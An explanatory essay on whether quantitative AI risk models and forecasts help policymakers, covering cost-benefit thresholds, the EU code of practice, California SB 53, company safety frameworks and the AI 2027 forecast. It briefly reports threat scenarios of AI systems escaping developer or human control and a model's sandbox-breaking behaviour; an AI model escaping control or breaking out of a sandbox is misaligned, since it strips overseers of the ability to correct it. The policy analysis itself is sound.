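A government that declines to estimate a risk still has to accept or reject each proposed safeguard. Suppose one costs $1 billion a year and would halve the annual probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. It is worth the money if

0.5 × *p* × $10 trillion > $1 billion,

which is true if *p* is above 0.02%. A government that considers the safeguard too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not anyone has written down a figure. The Environmental Protection Agency's totals likewise treated climate damage as zero once the agency stopped pricing it.

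The best answer to the objection is that a government can also reject a safeguard because it lacks the authority to impose it, just as the juror can acquit a defendant who is probably guilty. But courts demand strong proof because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, and with AI the greater harm may come from doing nothing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the possible errors in deciding whether to sign a proposed treaty to stop work towards superintelligence. Humanity may die out if governments wrongly refuse to sign, whereas governments that wrongly sign lose economic, medical and military benefits and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty.

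That difference is a reason to accept weaker proof, but we still need some standard. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it would justify almost any sacrifice.

### Policies that suit many estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. In this invented example, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A system for reporting AI accidents costs $1 billion, prevents $2 billion of ordinary damage and lowers the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth. A long pause in AI development costs $5 trillion and halves the risk. The table shows the net benefit of each policy if adopted alone.

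| Risk if nothing is done | Accident reporting | Long pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.1 billion | −$5 trillion |
| 1% | $11 billion | −$4.5 trillion |
| 20% | $201 billion | $5 trillion |

Accident reporting is worthwhile in every row, so a government can introduce it without settling the dispute about risk. The pause is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. A government that adopts only policies everyone can accept will do well if the risk is low, but may forgo trillions of dollars in benefits if it is high.

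Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this tension in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They list measures that would help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also recommend cautiously promoting competition and the open release of AI models, which would spread defensive tools but could make a superintelligence harder to control. That advice is not robust in their own sense, because it is sound only if a dangerous superintelligence is sufficiently unlikely or if governments could change course in time, and both are judgements about probability.

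By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had described more precisely which policies need strong justification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls for stronger justification for measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypass normal lawmaking. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend money on defences for hospitals, power grids and other targets, partly because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. This argument is strong for hackers, because good defences can stop them whichever model they use. It is less convincing for an AI system that escapes its developer's control, because a delay of a few months might be valuable if the developer used the time to find the fault.

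Officials can also ask how high a risk would have to be to justify a policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, rather than predicting the risk. Officials would still have to judge whether the actual risk is above that limit, but if the limit is very high or very low, this is easier than agreeing on a figure for the risk.

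### Whether breaking the risk into steps helps

A risk tree seems to avoid the objection, because there is good historical evidence for how often some of its steps occur. Those steps set an upper limit on the risk, whatever probabilities people assign to the others. For example, a hospital's insurer may know that intruders get into hospital networks 28% of the time, but have no idea whether the backups would then survive. The chance of losing the hospital's records this way is therefore between 0% and 28%.

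In Carlsmith's chain, that ceiling is too high to be useful. His first two premises are now close to certain, so the result depends on steps with no precedent, such as whether people would permanently lose control. Breaking the risk into steps doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, which now applies to the unprecedented steps.

Low risk estimates need particular care. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the total risk must also allow for the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose a tree gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the tree is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can estimate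 the chance that it is wrong, so the final number always includes a judgement from outside the model.

A tree does more to meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification, because citizens can ask for the evidence behind any step they find unconvincing. Some steps are also milestones that forecasters can be tested on, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts have a place in policy. They warn that a milestone's definition has to capture something important. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The tournament showed that even well-defined milestones can surprise nearly everyone, but forecasters learned of those errors within three years, soon enough to revise their views on the later steps.

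## Whether policymakers used the models or found them useful

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about whether governments should act on estimates of AI risk. It is a separate question whether officials have used such estimates or the models behind them, and some kinds of evidence on this are much stronger than others.

A legal duty to model risk shows that lawmakers want models, but not that anybody uses the results. A citation in an official report shows that the report's writers knew of the work. Modellers often report that they influenced a decision, but they have an interest in believing this and rarely know what else the decision-maker read. Testimony from users is better evidence, and a documented change in a decision is better still. The strongest evidence would be a controlled test in which some officials get a model and others do not.

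### Laws that require risk modelling

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced AI models to assess and limit what it calls systemic risks, and they can comply by following a code of practice. Under Measure 3.3 of the code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online in *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies will "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", starting from scenarios they have written for each risk.

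Measure 3.4 adds that companies must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words. One company might report a probability range and a range of damage in euros, while another calls the same risk "moderate". Both are acceptable if the method behind them is state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the act nor the code explains what makes a practice state of the art, who should decide, or how to judge between competing claims. It proposes an ongoing process among outside experts instead of a fixed list of methods.

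The decision to release a model depends mainly on tiers of risk, which companies define under Measure 4.1 by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Companies must consider their risk modelling when they apply the tiers, but they can choose whether to include risk estimates in the definitions. They must also leave a safety margin. For example, if a tier begins when a model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, and the test might understate the model's ability by ten percentage points, the company should act at 50%.

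The code does require one kind of forecast. For each of these risks, companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. An official could check these forecasts within a year or two, which is impossible with an estimate of extinction by 2100.

It is less clear who in government would use this material. When the experts who led the drafting of the chapter finished in July 2025, they complained that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office. They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. CADE's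 *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that two weeks before that date, the office met companies that had signed the code to discuss how data on the real-world use of models could improve risk assessments. Officials were therefore working on the inputs to risk models, but the meeting is not evidence that a model has affected a decision.

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, is more precise about the harm and even less precise about the method. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows, it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

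- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The law sets no probability at which a risk becomes material, so one company might use a threshold of 1% and another 0.01%. The definition also leaves out much of what SaferAI models. If criminals used an AI model to write emails for 1,000 attacks on hospitals, and each attack cost $2 million, the total damage would be $2 billion. But no single incident would come near $1 billion, and people would be directing the model throughout, so a developer could leave these attacks out of its assessment of catastrophic risk.

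Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds and respond when a model crosses one. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders may never learn whether officials found them useful.

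### How developers have complied

In December 2025 Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53 and praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". This flexibility is useful when nobody agrees on the best method, but it also lets a company comply without building a quantitative model.

Few companies seem to have gone much further than the law requires. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), a team at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from other high-risk industries. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score only 51%, but that is almost three times the median score, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. SaferAI develops quantitative risk models and thinks companies should use them, so its criteria may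 be stricter on this than another group's.

The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, reached a similar conclusion. It regularly asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies. In the *AI Safety Index* (2025), the panel found that companies still lacked transparent threat modelling, measurable thresholds and clear rules for when to add safeguards. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Meta with a more detailed account of how it identifies and models threats, but tells Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable. The institute reported that developers had updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some frameworks still had no quantitative thresholds. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect on what companies wrote down.

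The reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems reached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This change matters more for the value of risk models, because a risk estimate can affect a decision only if somebody would act differently on a high figure than on a low one. Even a perfect estimate won't change the decision of a company that will release a model whether the risk is 1% or 20%, but the same estimate would be very valuable if the company had firmly promised to stop at 10%.

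### What companies and governments relied on in late 2026

At the end of 2026, the main tools for assessing AI risk were capability tests and ratings in words. In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). In December, the UK's AI Security Institute said its test on a simulated company network supported OpenAI's rating of two models as "Critical" for cyber risk. Neither rating depends on a published estimate of how many attacks or how much damage to expect.

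One practical reason for this is that testers can run an AI model against a simulated network in hours, while filling in one of SaferAI's risk models can take an expert a month of part-time work. Another is that the SaferAI team itself advised against using its exact numbers for decisions. But when a company calls a risk "low", readers can't tell whether it means one in a hundred or one in a million.

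Later in November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested another way to set limits, based on how far AI systems exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on the limits, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

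If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives the next four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and one that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

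Perplexity appeals to people who have given up on agreeing about probabilities of catastrophe, because it is a single number on a continuous scale that companies can calculate without agreeing on any scenario of harm. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies can easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

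These are serious objections. A company that stopped improving its model's predictions could still use reinforcement learning to make it much better at hacking, and its perplexity might not fall at all. Under the proposal, somebody would also still have to judge risk to choose the limits and decide which safeguards are adequate at each one.

| Basis for a limit | What would trigger action | What it leaves out |
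|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model breaks into a well-defended test network | How many people would attack, whom, and with what success |
| Rating in words | Managers or reviewers rate a risk as "high" | How likely the harm is, and how sure they are |
| Perplexity | A model predicts text better than an agreed limit | Skills from later training, and how ability leads to harm |
| Quantitative risk model | Expected damage exceeds an agreed sum per year | Scenarios that nobody thought of |

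The quantitative risk model is the only one of the four whose estimates an official could compare directly with the cost of a safeguard. It also needs the most inputs that nobody can measure. A government could reasonably use a capability threshold to decide when to look closely at an AI model, and a risk model to decide what to do about it.

### The dispute over funding for forecasting

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argued in spring 2026 that there was little sign forecasts had led to better decisions. Its author had been ranked first on the prediction market Manifold for about a year. By the author's count, donors connected with effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting platforms, tournaments and research. Other causes with the same supporters could show results, such as hens out of cages and lives saved from malaria.

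The author compared forecasting to cryptocurrency because fans of each go looking for problems it might solve. The author also thought forecasting was easy to mistake for useful work because it is fun.

This complaint is about forecasting as a whole, not just AI risk models. But several of the exercises in this field depend on the same funders and forecasters. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's donors paid for its biosecurity survey and its studies of disagreement about AI risk partly because they hoped decision-makers would use them.

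The institute's chief executive replied that much of its influence is confidential. According to the reply, the institute has informed leading AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards, advised senior American national security officials, and contributed to research at government agencies in the United States and Britain. It has also given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and the British science ministry. The chief executive acknowledged having a stake in the matter and conceded that forecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

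Some of this is probably true, since companies and security agencies do keep their advisers' work secret. But outsiders can't check it, and advisers may sincerely overrate their own influence. If advisers who changed a decision would report influence 90% of the time, and those who did not would report it 60% of the time, a report should raise someone's probability of real influence from 50% to only 60%, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If a published record of a changed decision would turn up 50% of the time when the influence was real and 5% of the time when it was not, finding one should raise the probability from 50% to 91%.

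The public evidence is mostly citations. Major reports for policymakers, including the International AI Safety Report, cite the institute's studies. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament expected AI to solve most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's effects did not depend on progress on those benchmarks. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, later invited applications for work on better benchmarks. Its announcement cites the tournament, and the institute's chief executive was told that these findings helped to inspire the programme. This is good evidence that the tournament influenced a decision, but the decision was made by a private funder that had also supported the institute.

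A commenter doubted that influencing the companies' policies was an achievement, saying the policies were weak or ignored. Another objection was that the institute's advice had plausibly made the policies worse, because superforecasters tend to put the risk of extinction from AI very low, though the person who raised it admitted that this was hard to judge without more details. These objections assume a view of how dangerous AI is, but they are right that influence alone doesn't show a forecast was useful, since it may have changed a decision for the worse.

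The critic asked for an example of a decision that someone had made differently because of a forecast. One reader replied that they had used prediction markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference centre in California, and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep there. The critic found this interesting but was not persuaded.

Another reader warned that such markets understate the danger, because nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a nuclear weapon destroys a city, and in a quarter of those cases money becomes worthless. A gambler who cares only about money will ignore those cases and compare a 7.5% chance of winning with a 90% chance of losing. The fair price of the bet is then

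0.075/(0.075 + 0.90) = 7.7%.

A building manager who plans to evacuate at a true risk of 10% should therefore act when the market shows 7.7%. This correction is small, but it grows with the chance that nobody will be left to pay. A market on human extinction could show a probability near zero however great the real danger, which is one reason researchers pay experts for such forecasts instead.

### What officials want from a forecast

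A former policy adviser at the British Treasury, who led its economic response to the war in Ukraine and now runs a forecasting organisation, said that senior officials often do not know which risks they should be thinking about. The adviser said that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question, while officials need help finding the right question. People who had built AI forecasting tools told the adviser that their users wanted this help too.

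Officials also care little about small gains in accuracy. In the adviser's experience, numbers are most useful when they reveal that two people in the same meeting are 40 percentage points apart, even if neither number is right. Until then, both people may have been calling the event "likely" and assuming that they agreed.

Raw percentages seldom reach a minister because a private office or senior official tends to send them back as too technical. The adviser had worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. The adviser would consider structured forecasting a success if it led to a better-argued memo, even one with no probabilities and an unchanged recommendation. When asked about the large donor-funded forecasting reports, dozens of officials said they had no time to read them or had never heard of the platforms.

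The adviser has seen both sides, but their organisation sells training in the skills that officials are said to lack. The account also fits what happened to older models. Politicians who cited the Reactor Safety Study relied on its executive summary, and some officials who planned for chemical and biological attacks did not know that their own department's risk assessments existed.

The founder of two companies that have run internal forecasting markets since 2006 described the same problem from the supplier's side. Among more than 150 client companies, agencies and think tanks, those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. A manager who acted on an unwelcome forecast might have to admit a mistake or give up some control. The pattern is plausible, although a supplier has a motive to blame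 its customers, and it would apply to risk models as much as to markets.

The founder suggested that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. For example, a health ministry might decide in January that it will pay for offline backups if the estimated chance of a major attack on a hospital exceeds 20% by June. Officials would then have to explain themselves if the estimate was 30% and they did nothing. The evacuation threshold at Lighthaven is a small example of such an agreement, which may be why it was the clearest use anyone could name. The founder also found that leaders respond better to forecasts that form part of a story about a few possible futures than to a single percentage.

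### AI Pathways and the RAND assessment

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried to combine stories and percentages in a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. About 20 skilled forecasters and specialists in AI and policy took part. The workshop was meant to help American policymakers reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

The organisers first described four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI had advanced and in how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards one or another, and the organisers kept about 20 of the most important. They then matched these with possible government policies and turned them into forecasting questions, many conditional on a policy.

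For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030. The median forecasts were 51% and 68%, depending on policy towards computing hardware. An official might find that 17-point gap useful, but only five or six people answered each question on average, so one person's change of mind could have moved the median a long way. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that more thought or information could easily change them. The number of developers is also only an indirect guide to danger. Fewer developers might reach an agreement more easily, but each would have more power.

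The method starts with possible futures and ends with policies, so it suits what the Treasury adviser and the market founder say officials need. Metaculus hoped later workshops would be "even more directly useful for policy decisions", but its report does not name any official who used the first workshop.

A 2022 US law required the Department of Homeland Security to assess risks that could seriously set back human civilisation. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024 to support that assessment. The report covered six dangers: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI.

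Scientists can use craters and past eruptions to estimate the rates of asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. RAND gave no comparable probability for AI. It treated AI largely as something that could make the other dangers worse, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen or by destabilising a nuclear crisis. This was sensible given the evidence in 2024, and it avoided presenting a guess about AI as if it were as reliable as a measured rate for asteroids. But it also meant that officials could not use the assessment to decide how to divide money between AI and the other five dangers.

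Congress ordered the work, so it is better evidence of demand than voluntary reports are, but it does not show that anybody changed a plan after reading it. MTAIR could not have provided that evidence either, because the team never finished the stage in which experts were to supply probabilities.

### The California oil platforms

The best account of a model changing policy comes from outside AI. For decades, oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen, shipping interests and government agencies disagreed about what to do with several large oil platforms off Santa Barbara that were nearing the end of their lives. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that using a decision model moved the discussion to specific assumptions, aims and options. Twenty of 22 organisations then agreed on one plan, and California's legislature passed it almost unanimously as bill AB 2503.

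The 2010 law allows the state to approve leaving the lower part of a platform in the sea as an artificial reef. An invented example shows how a model can help people who want different things agree on such a plan. Each option gets a score from 0 to 100 on each of three aims.

| | Saves money | Protects marine life | Keeps the water clear for boats and nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
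| Remove the top | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Leave it in place | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Each group then decides how much each aim matters. An oil company might give the three aims weights of 50%, 10% and 40%. Its score for removing the top would then be 0.5 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 71.

| | Oil company (50/10/40) | Environmental group (10/50/40) | Fishermen (10/20/70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | 40 | 40 | 70 |
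| Remove the top | **71** | **75** | **72** |
| Leave it in place | 60 | 60 | 30 |

The three groups have different priorities, but removing the top is the best option for all of them. Without the table, they might have kept arguing about whether money or marine life matters more, even though the answer would not have changed the decision.

This is closer to a documented change of decision than anything in the AI literature, but the account comes from people who saw the project at first hand and recommend the software behind it. Cost could also explain the agreement. Partial removal is much cheaper, and the law shares the savings between the oil companies and the state, so both had a strong reason to support it. They may eventually have reached the same plan without the model.

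This case was also easier than AI policy because there were only a few options, engineers could estimate the costs, and biologists could count the fish around the platforms. The groups disagreed largely about priorities. People who disagree about AI risk mostly agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about whether it will happen, so letting them adjust the weights would do little to settle the dispute. A closer match would be a narrow question, such as which defences hospitals should buy against AI-assisted attacks, where there are few options and some data on costs.

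### AI 2027

The most widely read forecast of AI's near future is a story, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems might automate AI research and escape human control. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the following month that he had read it, and few if any AI risk trees have had a reader that senior.

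A set of quantitative models supported the story's dates. One of them extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In one version, each doubling of this length took 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal criticised this assumption in a long review in June 2025, because a curve of this kind reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes six months, the total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is finite:

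6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

The assumption also means that the distance to the goal has surprisingly little effect on the time needed to reach it. The table gives that time when the first doubling takes six months.

| Doublings needed | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (tasks about 1,000 times as long) | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 (tasks about a million times as long) | 120 months | 53 months |

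In the last column, a goal that is a thousand times further away takes only 14 months longer to reach. Someone who badly misjudged how capable AI is today, or how capable it has to be, would therefore get almost the same date. The date depends mostly on the shape of the curve, which the modellers chose by judgement. This is another case of structural uncertainty, as with the damage functions in climate models.

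The team accepted some of the criticism, revised the model, and later replaced it with a new one that gave somewhat later dates. Published models should work this way, and critics could not have corrected a bare opinion in the same way. But the revision came after the story had reached its largest audience, and few of its readers are likely to have followed a technical dispute about the appendix.

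*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* predicts that the forecasts in *AI 2027* will be wrong even with twice as much time. The speed of AI progress during 2026 makes that harder to defend. A commenter on the essay, who preferred work like *AI 2027* to conventional forecasting, valued it mainly for new ways to think about the problem and much less for the numbers. Vance's interest in *AI 2027* supports the view that officials will read this kind of work. The danger is that a vivid story can persuade people whether or not the model behind it is sound. Nobody has traced a particular government decision to *AI 2027*.

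### A test that nobody has published

No published study appears to have given some officials an AI risk model, given others the same information without it, and compared their decisions. Research on other fields doesn't fill this gap either. *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023), a review of work on computer simulation, reports that policymakers are more likely to use scientific evidence if they think it is good, it arrives in time, it fits their practical situation, and they have a close relationship with the researchers. Peer review, transparency and help for users increase trust in quantitative models.

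These findings concern whether officials use evidence, which is easier to study than whether it improves their decisions. The review also cites a more cynical argument that tools for public health officials are valuable mainly because they let officials show others that they are making good decisions, whether or not the decisions improve. If so, a legal duty to model risk could produce many models that have little effect.

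Researchers could test whether a fault tree helps officials with a simple experiment. They could give officials a written account of the hospital case from the start of this discussion and ask whether to spend money on better mail filters or on offline backups. The researchers would know the right answer because they invented the case. Half of the officials would also get the fault tree. If 40% chose correctly without the tree and 60% with it, about 95 officials in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

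A third group could get a tree with a missing branch that makes it point to the wrong option. If these officials did worse than those who had no tree, this would show how far people trust a diagram they cannot check. Jackson and colleagues suggest that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence. Researchers could test this by asking a fourth group to draw the tree themselves and counting how many noticed the missing branch.
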